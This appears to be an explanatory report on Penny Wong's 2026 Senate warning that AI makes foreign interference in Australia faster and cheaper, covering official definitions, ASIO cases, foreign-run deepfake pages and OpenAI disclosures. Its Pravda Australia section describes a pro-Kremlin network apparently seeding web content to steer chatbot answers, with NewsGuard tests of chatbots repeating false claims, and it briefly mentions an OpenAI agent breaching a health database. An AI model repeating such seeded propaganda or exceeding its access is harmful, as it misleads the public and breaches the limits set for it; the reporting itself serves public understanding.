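# Penny Wong's warning that AI makes foreign interference in Australia faster and cheaper

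## What is foreign interference, and why does it worry Australia?

Foreign interference is the Australian government's term for what other states do, secretly or by threats, to influence the country's politics and society for their own ends. It is a crime in Australia, and security officials have counted it among the country's main threats for most of the past decade. On 24 November 2026 Penny Wong, the foreign minister, told the Senate that artificial intelligence (AI) is making interference faster, cheaper and harder to recognise (Information Age, *AI making foreign interference 'faster, cheaper', Wong warns*, 2026). How far that claim holds depends partly on what counts as interference, much of which has little to do with computers.

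### What the term covers

The Department of Home Affairs' public booklet *Countering Foreign Interference in Australia* (2024) gives the fullest official definition of foreign interference. A foreign power must be behind the activity, either because someone acts on its behalf or because it directs, subsidises or actively collaborates in what they do. The activity must also either involve a threat to a person or be "clandestine or deceptive and detrimental to Australia's interests". The definition applies whether or not a message is true and whatever technology carries it, so a foreign power's covert campaign of entirely accurate statements would still count if it harmed Australian interests.

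The definition is less clear at the margins. A shorter web page, the Department of Home Affairs' *Defining foreign interference*, adds "corrupting" conduct, and an older departmental wording, quoted by Senator Paterson in *Our race against time to win the battle of the mind*, also includes "coercive". One of the 2024 booklet's examples is foreign states using economic pressure to push universities into bad contracts. That need not be secret or threaten anyone, so it is hard to see how it meets the booklet's own test. Michael Kennedy, who teaches policing studies at the University of New England, called the term "vague" in SBS's *'Serious crime' or 'tiny risk'* and said it had no clear-cut definition. He has a point about the margins, but the core meaning is stable enough. Foreign interference is covert, deceptive, corrupting or coercive activity, by or for a foreign power, that runs against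 Australia's interests.

Foreign influence is the lawful counterpart of foreign interference. All governments, including Australia's, try to persuade others, and Home Affairs does not object to open diplomacy, lobbying or cultural programmes. An ambassador who signs a newspaper column criticising an Australian tariff is exercising influence. If the embassy secretly paid an Australian academic to publish the same column under the academic's own name, that would probably be interference.

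Espionage is the theft of information for a foreign power, whereas interference is an attempt to change something. Mike Burgess, who heads the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), the domestic security service, described a case of espionage in a June 2026 speech, which Gunaratna (2026) reprinted in full in *The changing Australian threat landscape*. A foreign spy posing as a consultant paid an Australian with a security clearance for two reports on relations with Pacific neighbours, then offered money for inside information on AUKUS, the nuclear-submarine partnership with the United States and Britain. The Australian grew suspicious and reported the contact. Among other things, the spy wanted to know where Australian public opinion was heading, and the answer might have been useful for interference later. Burgess (2025), in *ASIO Annual Threat Assessment 2025*, had already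 predicted that by 2030 foreign services would put more effort into undermining community support for the submarines.

Disinformation is false or misleading material spread with intent to deceive. (Misinformation is such material spread without that intent.) A party supporter who invents a story about a rival candidate the night before a vote is spreading disinformation, even if no foreign state is involved. The Electoral Integrity Assurance Taskforce is a group of federal agencies that advises the electoral commissioner. Its *Election Security Environment Overview* (2025) states that most disinformation involves no foreign power. Disinformation is also foreign interference when a foreign power covertly directs it. So a count of fake videos in an Australian election is weak evidence about foreign interference until someone works out who made them.

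### Mostly a matter of people

The Home Affairs booklet gives an example of interference in each of five parts of Australian life, and only one example has an online element. In the political example, a foreign power covertly directs a member of the community to donate to a politician's campaign. The politician, now well disposed to the donor, agrees to take a position that suits the foreign power. The donor and the foreign power have both committed interference, but the politician, who did not know about their connection, has not. In the media example, board members with undisclosed links to a foreign government press a newspaper's editors to reduce coverage of an awkward subject, and the editors do not know why.

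Foreign governments treat diaspora communities more harshly. In one example, a man called Jesse attends a lawful protest in an Australian city about politics in another country, and notices someone photographing the crowd. Strangers then harass him online, authorities overseas question and threaten his family, and he starts to watch what he says. Burgess's 2025 assessment described a real case of what ASIO calls coerced repatriation, in which a foreign government applies so much pressure that the victim sees no choice but to leave Australia. To pressure a dual national, the foreign authorities secretly paid people in his community to track him down, had an official phone him at all hours, threatened his wife and parents, and seized the family's savings abroad.

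All this takes labour and carries some risk of arrest. Burgess said in the same speech that ASIO's more aggressive work against spies had made Australia a harder and more expensive place for them to operate. As a result, he said, foreign services were turning to proxies, including private investigators who may not know whom they are working for and others who almost certainly do. Cost was already shaping the methods of interference before AI became a factor.

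One form of foreign interference is the online influence operation, an organised campaign to shift opinion or behaviour while hiding who is behind it. Burgess described one in a November 2025 lecture at the Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank. According to Arab News' *Australian spy chief says ‘state sanctioned trolls’ sowing social discord*, ASIO was investigating pro-Russian influencers who worked with an offshore media organisation to condemn Australia's support for Ukraine, and who also posted inflammatory commentary on anti-immigration protests and pro-Palestinian marches. The broadcaster SBS reported Burgess's view that the media organisation "almost certainly receives direction from Russian intelligence".

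That "almost certainly" is an example of attribution, which means establishing, to a stated level of confidence, who is behind an operation. Attribution matters more online than in most other forms of interference, because readers can tell little about who is behind a stranger's account. Deepfakes, which are AI-made video, images or audio that show real people saying or doing things they did not, make the problem worse. The electoral taskforce was already warning voters about deepfakes before the 2025 federal election. It was still fairly calm overall at that point, judging that attempts to interfere in Australian democracy were common but did not often succeed.

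### From the Dastyari affair to "extreme levels"

The public story starts with Sam Dastyari, a Labor senator from New South Wales. In September 2016 he gave up a frontbench job after an uproar over payments from Chinese companies, which he had declared. One company had covered $44,000 of his legal bills. In late 2017 he faced a more serious controversy over his dealings with Huang Xiangmo, a Chinese property developer and a large donor to Australian parties. BloombergQuint's *Australia Seeks Foreign-Meddling Curbs After China Dust-Up* (2017) reported that Dastyari resigned from a senior party position after acknowledging that he had warned a Chinese businessman about taps on the man's phones. On 12 December he announced that he would leave the Senate.

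The affair exposed a gap in the law. SBS reported at the time that the attorney-general, George Brandis, thought the conduct alleged against Dastyari fell short of the existing treason and espionage offences. Days before the senator's announcement, the prime minister had introduced a bill to fill the gap. In *Speech introducing the National Security Legislation Amendment (Espionage and Foreign Interference) Bill*, Turnbull (2017) distinguished interference from legitimate influence as conduct that is "covert, coercive or corrupt", and officials have used some version of that distinction ever since. Parliament passed the new offences in June 2018. The scandal drew attention to the bill, but the bill arose from a review Turnbull had ordered in August 2016, whose findings remain secret.

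In the same speech, Turnbull mentioned media reports that the Chinese Communist Party was covertly trying to influence Australian politicians, universities and newsrooms, which is the older, personal kind of interference. He also said Russian agents had reached 126 million Facebook users in the United States, and described "the mass production, the democratisation if you like, of disinformation". That was nine years before Wong's speech and five years before ChatGPT. The complaint that technology has made deception cheap is therefore not new, and Wong's warning adds to it only if AI has made deception much cheaper than social media already had.

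Terrorism was ASIO's priority in the 2000s. In February 2025, Burgess said that espionage and foreign interference had overtaken it in the 2020s, before ASIO raised the terrorism threat level again in 2024. He said espionage and interference had reached "extreme levels" and that he expected them to intensify. He also disclosed that at least three countries had plotted to physically harm people living in Australia.

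The most violent example so far involved Iran. In August 2025, Jose reported for Reuters, Australia accused Iran of directing two antisemitic arson attacks, one in Sydney and one in Melbourne, and expelled its ambassador, the first such expulsion since the Second World War. In December, ASIO's acting head, Noyes (2025), told senators in *Senate Estimates opening statement* that some states were using criminals as proxies for interference, espionage and political violence.

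### What ASIO said in June 2026

Burgess gave his seventh annual threat assessment on 24 June 2026. ASIO's heads rarely spoke in public before he began the series in 2020, and The Strategist's *Many, varied audiences for ASIO’s Annual Threat Assessment* (2026) points out that the speech is partly a message to the people threatening Australia. Burgess therefore chooses what to include for its effect as well as to inform. The 2026 speech came six months after the attack on a Jewish celebration at Bondi Beach that killed 15 people, and he spent much of it on terrorism.

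Burgess described foreign interference as being at "extreme levels", the same phrase he used in 2025. ASIO publishes a graded scale for terrorism but none for interference, so outsiders cannot tell from the phrase whether things had got worse. The cases he described are more informative. In one, a foreign regime had spent ten years trying to force a man home to face unspecified corruption allegations. Officials rang his house late at night, and one came to Australia posing as a tourist to escort him back. When he still refused, the regime detained some of his relatives. Another relative, who flew over from Australia to try to resolve the matter, could leave only after agreeing to file reports on the man.

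Burgess said at least five regimes were using such tactics against people in Australia, up from four the year before. He said one country had coerced at least eight people into leaving in 2023 alone, including five citizens or permanent residents, and that three never came back. He thought these cases were a fraction of the true number, because victims are usually too frightened to report them.

He named none of those countries. The only state he named for its conduct in Australia was Iran. He said an Australian citizen based in Iran, a senior agent of the Revolutionary Guard's Qods Force, had arranged the firebombing of a Jewish-linked restaurant in Sydney, and that a former Australian resident in Iraq had directed the attack on a Melbourne synagogue. He also said state hackers had got into the network of an Australian infrastructure provider, apparently to prepare for sabotage. He blamed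 "one nation state in particular" for most activity of that kind but didn't say which.

Burgess mentioned AI once, near the end, in a list of new tools that ASIO itself was adopting. He did not mention foreign states using it. This is a little surprising, because in February 2025 he had predicted that AI would help spies and enable disinformation and deepfakes, and in the November lecture, SBS reported, he had worried about it taking disinformation "to entirely new levels". The omission doesn't show much, since he told his audience that there were other operations he could not discuss, including attempts to manipulate Australian democracy. Still, five months before Wong's speech, the most detailed public account of interference in Australia was about phone calls, frightened relatives, hired criminals and hackers, and it contained no example of a foreign power using AI.

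A different agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles electronic intelligence and cyber security, warned about AI much more forcefully that October. It called AI an "unprecedented" threat and pointed to hackers linked to China, Russia and North Korea, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026). Its warning was about break-ins to computer networks, which are separate from campaigns to sway opinion, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other. Both worries are largely about frontier AI, the most capable general AI models at a given time, and AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps with little human direction.

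### Why the foreign minister speaks about it

Wong runs Australia's diplomacy, but the Department of Home Affairs is mainly responsible for countering interference within the country. It houses the centre that coordinates the government's response, while police and intelligence officers carry out operations through joint taskforces. The national coordinator, Ciara Spencer, introduces these arrangements in a message on the department's *Countering foreign interference* page.

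Foreign interference is partly the foreign minister's concern because the people ordering it are usually abroad. Burgess said the plotters in two of the plots to harm people that he described in 2025 were "beyond the reach of Australian law". In such cases, Australia is mostly left with diplomacy. It can complain to the government concerned, act jointly with allies or, as it did with Iran, send an ambassador home. Wong's department also takes the public's complaints about foreign diplomats who misbehave in Australia. The transcript in the Minister for Foreign Affairs' *2GB* (2017) shows that Julie Bishop, an earlier foreign minister, discussed both Dastyari and spies in a Sydney radio interview on the day he announced his exit. Wong was then Labor's leader in the Senate.

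Wong's November 2026 speech also covered much more than interference. Reuters' *Australia to treat AI as key foreign policy challenge* (2026) previewed it as a speech about how Australian foreign policy was changing, with AI discussed alongside the rise of middle powers and US-China rivalry. In the passages that Xinhua's *AI transforming foundations of global power* (2026) quoted, Wong described AI as a source of economic and strategic power, and said Australia would work with partners so that the race to build frontier AI did not reward "speed over prudence".

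## What did Wong tell the Senate on 24 November 2026?

Penny Wong gave a 35-minute speech in the Senate titled "Securing Australia's future in a changing world: Australian foreign policy for a new era". She named six large shifts, including technology, and in that part of the speech she said AI was making foreign interference "faster, cheaper, and harder to recognise". News reports carry only a handful of sentences from the passage, and these contain no figures, named operation or named culprit.

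### A speech instead of a white paper

Australian governments have usually made statements of this kind in a white paper, a long official document that sets out policy for years ahead. The last one on foreign policy came out in 2017. According to *防境外勢力干預民主 澳洲將AI列為國安重大挑戰* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese article compiled from foreign news reports, Wong thought white papers went out of date too quickly and chose to give a landmark speech instead.

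Lowy Institute's *Penny Wong and the unlamented death of the foreign policy White Paper*, published two days after the speech, gives a history of these papers that supports her. The first, in 1997, set out a 15-year outlook, but the Asian financial crisis soon proved its optimistic assumptions about regional growth wrong. The 2003 paper was about twice as long, and the article considers it largely a crude justification for the invasion of Iraq, which began a month later. Labor's only attempt, in 2012, was a 320-page paper on Asia. The article calls Wong's speech "White Paper-lite" and welcomes the change from a white paper to a speech, partly because a minister can easily update a speech.

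A document of a hundred pages or more has room for evidence, but Wong had only about six minutes for each shift if she divided her time evenly, and she also had to explain what the government was doing. The reported passage on interference may therefore be thin because the speech was short rather than because the government lacks evidence. Either way, it doesn't give outsiders the evidence they would need to check her claim.

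### The six shifts

In its preview, Reuters listed four shifts besides technology:

- changes in how the United States and China define and pursue their interests
- the influence of middle powers, countries with some weight in the world that are not great powers
- the growing threat or use of force and coercion
- the increasing difficulty of getting countries to act together

Reuters also mentioned strategic competition between the United States and China, which may be the sixth shift or part of the changes in how those two countries pursue their interests.

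Interference was one of several pressures Wong described. According to Information Age, she said cyberattacks were becoming more frequent and dangerous, and that trade, investment, shipping lanes, food security, undersea cables and critical minerals had all become weapons. She said the United States and China were competing "with less regard for the guardrails" that used to keep their rivalry from turning into conflict. Cedar News' *Amid changing threats, Australia should be a world leader on AI* (2026) described her response as a strategy centred on Southeast Asia and the Pacific, with investment in connectivity and development.

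The government was already dealing with AI when Wong spoke, so she would have found it hard to leave out. Earlier in November the government had announced tougher rules for AI companies, after it emerged that an OpenAI agent had breached the national health system's database. Reuters did not mention a foreign power in connection with the breach, so it is not an example of the interference Wong warned about. In September, as 葉 recounted, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had called for global cooperation and guardrails on AI while visiting the United Nations. Australia and China had also agreed to hold talks on AI after a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders.

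### The argument about AI

Wong's broadest claim was that technology was transforming the "foundations and the dimensions of economic and strategic power". She said AI and other emerging technologies were "spreading and disrupting faster than any previous revolutionary technologies", and that nobody could fully foresee how they would reorder lives, economies and militaries. These claims alone don't imply anything about foreign interference, because a technology could remake an economy without giving foreign states much help in deceiving the public.

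In the sentence Information Age quoted, Wong said technology was already changing how countries fight wars, "how information is manipulated" and "how foreign actors can interfere in our societies". She listed the last two side by side without saying that one leads to the other. The difference matters because a lot of interference doesn't depend on manipulating information. For example, a regime can intimidate a man by ringing him late at night and detaining his relatives. If Wong meant that new ways of manipulating information give foreign states new ways to interfere, her warning is mainly about online influence operations. If she meant that AI helps with interference of every kind, she needed a further argument about threats, bribes and hired proxies, and the reports don't contain one.

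The phrase "foreign actors" is also broader than the official definition of interference. It would cover an overseas business that invents Australian political scandals to earn advertising money, with no government involved.

Wong then said the threat of interference "is becoming more sophisticated". Information Age opened its article by attributing this to AI, which is probably what she meant, although the quotation doesn't include a cause.

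Wong then said, in the line that made the headlines, that AI makes foreign interference faster, cheaper and "harder to recognise". Any of these three claims could be true without the others. Interference gets faster if its organisers need less time to prepare and run an operation. It gets cheaper if the same operation takes less money or labour. "Harder to recognise" is more ambiguous, because Wong did not say, in the words quoted, who would find it harder. She may have meant ordinary people, who would be less likely to notice that a post came from a foreign campaign, or she may have meant the authorities.

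The Australian Federal Police (AFP), which investigates foreign interference offences, has raised a version of the second worry. Its October submission to a parliamentary committee on AI was published in the same week as the speech. Information Age reported that deputy commissioner Ian McCartney wrote in the submission that more accessible AI tools were "likely" to blur the line between state-sponsored activity, ordinary crime and broader influence activities. Investigators could then recognise a campaign as fake but still not know whether a government was behind it. McCartney's prediction was more cautious than Wong's statement, which was in the present tense.

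Wong said that AI was already changing how interference worked, but ASIO's public account of interference five months earlier had contained no example of a foreign power using AI. She may well have been relying on intelligence that ASIO had left out, or on events since June. All three of her claims are also comparisons, and the reports give no starting point for them. She may have been comparing 2026 with the years before social media or with the years just before ChatGPT.

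Wong's line is about how easily a foreign state can mount and hide an operation. She did not say in any of the quoted sentences that interference was working better, and a cheap campaign may persuade almost nobody. It would be a mistake to quote her line as a claim that foreign states are changing Australian votes.

### Which operations did she have in mind?

Reuters wrote that Wong would make the claim while "citing recent foreign disinformation operations", but didn't identify the operations or say whether they targeted Australia or used AI. Nothing else in the coverage suggests that she gave examples. Information Age, which reported after she had spoken, mentioned no operations.

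Neither outlet reported that Wong blamed a particular state for interference. She named the United States and China, but as rivals to each other. She has accused a government by name on other occasions. Cove, in *Penny Wong accuses Iran of interference in Australia*, reported that during a visit to London she accused Iran of projecting a "malign influence" into Australia, at a time when more than 20 other countries were also condemning Iran. If Wong did hold back in November, the reasons could include the new talks with China and uncertainty about who was responsible, but this is guesswork.

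### What she was going to say and what she said

Several widely read accounts of the speech came out before Wong gave it. The News International's *Australia eyes AI as major foreign policy challenge to gobal democracy* (2026) explained that her office had released excerpts in advance, and Reuters' story of 23 November repeatedly describes what Wong "will say". The advance wording matches reports of the delivered speech almost exactly where the two can be compared. In the line about shaping the international order on AI, for instance, she added only the word "And".

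The excerpts are therefore a good guide to what she said, but they are weaker evidence where no later report repeats them. She very likely mentioned disinformation operations and promised to strengthen critical technology, infrastructure and cyber resilience, though no later report repeats either remark.

Reporters' paraphrases need more care because they can change the meaning of Wong's words. Reuters reported that she warned of interference in "Australia's democracy", and The News International wrote of "democratic institutions". Information Age quoted her as saying "our societies" in the Senate, which would also cover the intimidation of migrants and pressure on universities. The News International also changed "harder to recognise" to "harder-to-detect", which sounds more like a problem for intelligence agencies than for the public.

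A bigger discrepancy concerns data centres, the large computing sites that run AI. 葉 wrote that the speech directly addressed fears of foreign interference in Australia's AI data centres, but that article appeared on the morning of 23 November, the day before Wong spoke. Information Age and The News International treated the data-centre warning as background to the speech. The News International attributed it to Burgess alone, and Information Age to Burgess and the home affairs minister, Tony Burke. It is safer to attribute the warning to them than to Wong.

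### What she had said before

Wong had given a stark warning about AI before, but it was about weapons. AAP's *Australia warns AI 'challenges the future of humanity'* covered her speech to the United Nations Security Council, which raised concerns about AI in nuclear weapons and unmanned systems, and about the catastrophes that might follow without human oversight.

Wong had also talked about interference in November 2025, in her *AIIA Gala Dinner Keynote Address* to the Australian Institute of International Affairs, but her main theme then was Australia's ability to withstand it. Open Forum's *From three strands to four Rs* summarised her reasoning that a cohesive society, trusted institutions and strong defences against foreign interference make Australia a harder target and so "raise the costs" for any state that might try to coerce it.

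A year later she warned that AI lowers the costs. The two statements are compatible, because AI can cut what a state pays people to interfere in Australia without reducing most of the risks, which include exposure, expulsions and a public that stops listening. It would weaken the 2025 argument more if interference had become harder to recognise, since a state that expects nobody to notice has less reason to fear the consequences.

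Foreign interference came up again in Manila on 23 July 2026, when Wong took questions after a speech at De La Salle University. The transcript, the Australian Foreign Minister's *Q&A* (2026), lists foreign interference, Taiwan and a Chinese missile test among its subjects, but not AI. Three weeks later, in a lecture at the Lowy Institute, she stressed a domestic threat. Michael West Media's *Monoculture threatens nation’s security, minister warns* (2026) reported that she attacked One Nation, Pauline Hanson's party, for wanting a monoculture. Wong argued that this would damage national security and leave Australia with "no friends to work with".

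In November 2026, apparently for the first time, Wong tied AI to foreign interference and ranked technology with great-power rivalry as a force that foreign policy has to deal with. Burgess had already linked AI to interference for the government in February 2025, but as a prediction. Wong's claim is stronger mainly because she described AI's effect on interference as already happening.

### How people received it

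Media outlets emphasised different parts of the speech. Information Age led with interference, and Cedar News with the idea that Australia should be a world leader on AI. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported the passages on AI and global power but left out interference. Its report was only a few paragraphs long, so the omission may not be significant, although Australian politicians have often accused Beijing of interference. The Lowy Institute's article focused mainly on the format.

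The News International described a domestic argument over AI that had little to do with foreign states. Opposition politicians objected to possible copyright exemptions for technology companies, and business groups wanted clearer rules under a proposed "digital duty of care".

The most pointed response came from the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers and publishes Information Age. Its chief executive, Prins Ralston, said Wong was "right to treat AI as a security issue" but added that "you can't shape a technology you can't operate". He complained that the hardware chain Bunnings was cutting 40 per cent of its technology team and moving the work offshore, and that Qantas was cutting 850 corporate jobs under an outsourcing deal. The society has an obvious interest in making this complaint, and neither example has much to do with interference. Ralston's other example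 is more relevant. Ten days before he spoke, a single fault at Microsoft had disrupted both the AFP and ASIO, the agencies Australia relies on to catch foreign interference.

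## Which AI-assisted foreign operations have targeted Australia?

Reuters' preview said Wong would cite recent foreign disinformation operations, and by November 2026 there were many she could cite. That year, journalists and fact-checkers had exposed hundreds of Facebook pages, run mostly from Sri Lanka and Vietnam, that posted AI-made images and videos about Australian politics. Most of these pages seem to exist to make money. A pro-Russian network had also published thousands of articles on a website aimed at Australians, though it may rely on AI systems more to read its articles than to write them. No publicly known case has clear evidence of both AI use and foreign state control.

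### The Sri Lankan deepfake network

On 9 September 2026 the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, reported that Australian researchers had found a foreign network of hundreds of Facebook pages that used AI deepfakes to impersonate Australian politicians. According to the Lowy Institute's *Hostile influence peddling, slopaganda style*, published two weeks later, the network had links to an influencer business in Sri Lanka. Facebook had paid the owners of 10 per cent of the pages for the attention their posts attracted.

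The 10 per cent figure doesn't show that the other 90 per cent of pages had a political purpose. Some may have made money in other ways, such as by sending readers to a website full of advertisements, and some may have been too new or too small to qualify for payments. The business link and the payments point to a commercial motive, but they don't show whether anyone was paying the business to do this. It is also unclear how many Australians saw the deepfakes, because the Lowy article gives no audience figures and hundreds of pages with few followers could reach fewer people than one popular page.

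The article is mainly about what such networks could become. It uses "AI slop" for material that people mass-produce with AI to attract attention, and "slopaganda" for slop that serves as propaganda. According to the article, most slop is commercial, and finding some does not prove that there is an influence operation. But a hostile state could use the same tools and methods and disguise its propaganda as ordinary clickbait.

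The closest examples in the Lowy Institute article come from Singapore. Journalists there found hundreds of YouTube videos making false or misleading claims about the country's foreign policy, economy and leaders. The accounts that posted them seemed to be centrally coordinated. The journalists also found TikTok accounts on which AI-generated women, with reused voices and recycled scripts, portrayed Singapore as economically reliant on China. The article presents evidence of coordination but doesn't identify a government behind either campaign. It makes a good case that states could use a network like the Sri Lankan one, but gives no evidence that a state has done so in Australia.

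### Clickbait pages

The September report surprised many, according to the same article, but *The Repost #10* (2026), a newsletter from RMIT, a Melbourne university, had described similar activity in March, when it summarised an earlier ABC investigation. The ABC's verification team analysed about 370 images that 14 foreign-run Facebook accounts had posted in a single week, an average of just under four a day per account. More than half showed Pauline Hanson, usually as a crusader against her political opponents, while Anthony Albanese was portrayed less favourably. Most of the accounts appeared to be trying to make money, most commonly by linking to fake news sites that could show readers advertisements.

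An account in Vietnam that posted deepfakes also created a Facebook group called "Team Pauline Hanson", which had almost 50,000 members at one point and has since disappeared. Hanson and Sky News presenter Peta Credlin, both frequent subjects of the fakes, told the ABC that they had to answer questions from the public about them.

Fact-checkers at Australian Associated Press (AAP), a news agency, have exposed many similar pages. In February 2026, AAP's *Foreign Facebook page using AI-generated women to stir immigration outrage* described a page called Inside Australia, whose operators were in Sri Lanka. Its videos showed what appeared to be young Australian women railing against immigration at protests. AAP judged that AI had made the women because their mouths moved unnaturally and text in the videos was garbled. Some of the videos had more than a million views, which is a lot for Australian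 politics, although the figure may include repeat views and people overseas.

RMIT reported that the same page also posted AI-made videos of Muslims and immigrants demanding special treatment. A different page shared a screenshot from one of the videos, which drew more than 15,000 comments, many from people who seemed to think it was real.

Wong is a regular target. Elmas's *Foreign disinformation network targets Australians with fake breaking news* described a page called 365 Daily News, which began posting about Australian politics in August 2026. Facebook's records show that the page is managed from Vietnam. On 9 September it claimed that Hanson had questioned Wong about an $82 million funding controversy at Senate Estimates, the hearings at which senators examine government spending. There were no such hearings that month. Other foreign-run pages published near-identical posts, and many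 people who shared the story appeared to believe it. AAP's *Vietnam disinformation pages masquerade as Australian news sites* covered an invented bill to bar overseas-born Australians from certain positions in parliament, which targeted the Malaysian-born Wong.

How much of this depends on AI is less certain. Elmas did not report that AI had written the posts on 365 Daily News. Indonesian accounts had posted the text of one, about an insult Albanese supposedly aimed at Credlin, as early as April, so the page may have copied it. The evidence of AI use is better for images. Summers, in *Australian news sensationalised with clickbait AI images*, found a Sri Lankan page passing off AI images as photographs of breaking news. Three days after Wong's speech, Driver reported in *AI images of double-amputee MP spread by disinformation pages* that foreign-run pages were posting AI images of the federal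 MP Helen Haines in a wheelchair, along with made-up quotes, while she recovered from an alleged vehicle attack.

The evidence for a commercial motive is circumstantial but fairly strong. AAP's *The fake political news pages fooling countless Aussies* examined three pages, with more than 36,000 followers between them, that all sent readers to soapspoiler.net. The name apparently dates from when the pages were fan pages for *Emmerdale*, a British soap opera. The simpler explanation is that a business switched to a more profitable subject, though a foreign intelligence service could have bought old fan pages as cover.

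Similar businesses target other countries. ISD's *Hate for profit* (2025) identified more than 100 Facebook pages and groups that people in Sri Lanka were using to spread anti-migrant messages aimed at Britain. The pages and groups had more than 1.6 million followers in total. ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, concluded that the motive was "seemingly purely for profit". Nobody has shown a link between that network and the one the ABC reported in September.

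A commercial motive would also explain why the pages favour Hanson. Angry posts about immigration and "Labor corruption" attract clicks, whether or not their writers support her. The posts may still have a political effect, since they can lead Australians to believe invented scandals about Wong. But without a foreign power behind them, they aren't foreign interference. If these pages were the recent operations Wong had in mind, her examples fall outside her own government's definition.

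Vietnam passed South-East Asia's first law regulating AI in March, according to The Star's *'Industrial' clickbait disinformation targets Australian politics* (2026), a report by the French news agency Agence France-Presse. The law requires companies to label AI-generated content clearly, but Vietnamese-run pages were still publishing invented Australian news in September.

### Pravda Australia

The clearest political case is Pravda Australia, a website that presents itself as a news outlet and republishes pro-Kremlin material. Lavoipierre and Workman (2025) described it in *Pro-Russian influence operation targeting Australia in lead-up to election*, published by the ABC on 3 May 2025, the day of the federal election. The site is one of roughly 180 largely automated sites in what researchers call the Pravda network, which has no connection with the old Russian newspaper.

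The site began publishing in November 2024. Its output rose sharply in mid-March 2025, two weeks before Albanese called the election, and reached as many as 155 stories a day. By polling day it had published more than 6,300 stories, about 40 per cent of them focused on Australia.

The site published almost no original writing, and mostly copied word for word from Russian propaganda outlets and a few channels on the messaging app Telegram. Roughly a quarter of the articles came from Simeon Boikov, a pro-Kremlin Australian influencer. He had been living in the Russian consulate in Sydney since January 2023 to avoid arrest over an alleged assault. He told the ABC he hadn't known the site was using his posts, but that "it warms my heart". Almost one in six articles came from a second channel, which often carries far-right views. The ABC had no reason to think its owner knew about the copying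 either.

Software evidently does the copying, but a simple program could have done that years ago, without the kind of AI Wong was talking about. AI is relevant because the posts may be meant to influence chatbots. Chatbots are trained on text from the internet, and many also search it, so a claim that appears on enough websites may turn up in their answers. McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites, told the ABC that the network seemed to exist "solely" to affect chatbots. Sadeghi pointed out that its owners had made no effort to build a human audience on social media.

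The ABC treated the theory as confirmed because John Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who became a Kremlin propagandist, had told a roundtable in Moscow in January 2025 that propaganda should "train AI models". Dougan also boasted that his websites had infected about 35 per cent of the world's AI, but it is unclear what that number could mean, and a propagandist has an obvious reason to exaggerate. Guillaume Kuster, whose Finnish company CheckFirst investigated the network with the Digital Forensic Research Lab, part of an American think tank, was more careful. He told Shvets and Scherer, in *Australia's spy boss warned of a Russian threat*, that the researchers couldn't conclude that anyone had designed the network to influence chatbots, only that it was having that effect. They had also found nearly 2,000 links to Pravda sites on Wikipedia.

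Very few Australians read the site directly. A spokesperson for the Australian Electoral Commission said its web traffic was "very low". Its Telegram channel had fewer than ten subscribers, and fewer than ten posts on X had linked to the site in the previous month. Sean Minor of Recorded Future, the private intelligence firm that spotted the site, called it "low-level, insignificant activity".

NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on ten false claims that were circulating about Australia. It put each claim to each chatbot as a neutral question, as a leading question, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread the claim. Of the 300 answers, 50 contained false information, 233 debunked the claim and 17 gave no information. The chatbots did worst when the user wanted to spread the claim, so a voter who asked an innocent question would have got a false answer less often than the overall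 rate of 17 per cent suggests.

A false answer also did not prove that Pravda had caused it. NewsGuard chose claims that were spreading online generally, and one of them, that the "Bank of Australia" had sued Wong for promoting a cryptocurrency platform, sounds more like a scam advertisement than Russian propaganda. The test took place in mid-March, just as Pravda Australia was increasing its output, and NewsGuard had not yet seen a campaign in Australia to influence AI models. The result is better treated as a starting point for measuring the site's influence.

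Near the end of the campaign, the ABC ran its own smaller test. Two chatbots wrongly indicated that an "Australian Muslim Party" existed, and one explained in detail why the party was founded. The rate of false answers hadn't risen significantly since March, but about six weeks may have been too short to tell. A chatbot that searches the web can find a new site within days, but one that relies on its training won't reflect the site until its makers train a new version.

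NewsGuard's tests on American topics produced false answers 33 per cent of the time, about twice the Australian rate. Researchers attributed the difference partly to a larger and longer-running campaign in the United States. If they were right, the Australian rate could have risen as the site grew. Companies have since replaced the models in both tests with far more capable ones, so neither figure reliably shows how chatbots behave now.

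The network is probably a Russian operation, but the evidence doesn't identify who directs it. The Digital Forensic Research Lab traced its origins to a few news sites that operated from Russian-occupied Crimea in 2014, and its content is consistently pro-Kremlin. When the ABC's report came out, James Paterson, the opposition's home affairs spokesman, was still asking the electoral taskforce to investigate.

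### A comparison from OpenAI

The evidence in the Pravda and Facebook cases comes from what outsiders can see of a website or a page. An AI company can also see what its users ask for. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, described a Russian campaign it called "Dark Clark" and an Iranian one it called "Bogus Bylines". Neither has a known link to Australia, but they show more clearly than any Australian case how states use AI.

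Antoniuk (2026) explained in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Russians mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. They set up a bogus research centre, supposedly devoted to the Indian diaspora in the region, and recruited local people who apparently did not know who they were working for. The local staff did much of the published research. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials.

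The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. They used ChatGPT to polish the articles, write pitches to editors and produce batches of social media comments that hardly anyone noticed. OpenAI didn't name the outlets. One could have been Australian, but nothing published suggests that.

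Both campaigns did best when they used real publications or real people. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reported OpenAI's finding that planting stories in established media seemed to reach more people than running fake accounts. The Russians apparently used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their bosses. OpenAI thought that both operations closely resembled complex operations from before AI, except that AI made some of the work easier. At least for these two campaigns, this supports Wong's claim that AI makes interference faster, and perhaps cheaper, more than it supports the idea that AI has transformed how states interfere.

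The company's evidence for who was responsible included the language of the prompts, signs that the users were in Russia and Iran, and the internal reports. It suggested a link between the Russian campaign and a reported successor to the influence operations of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late founder of the Wagner mercenary group, but did not formally blame that organisation. It did not identify an organisation behind the Iranian campaign.

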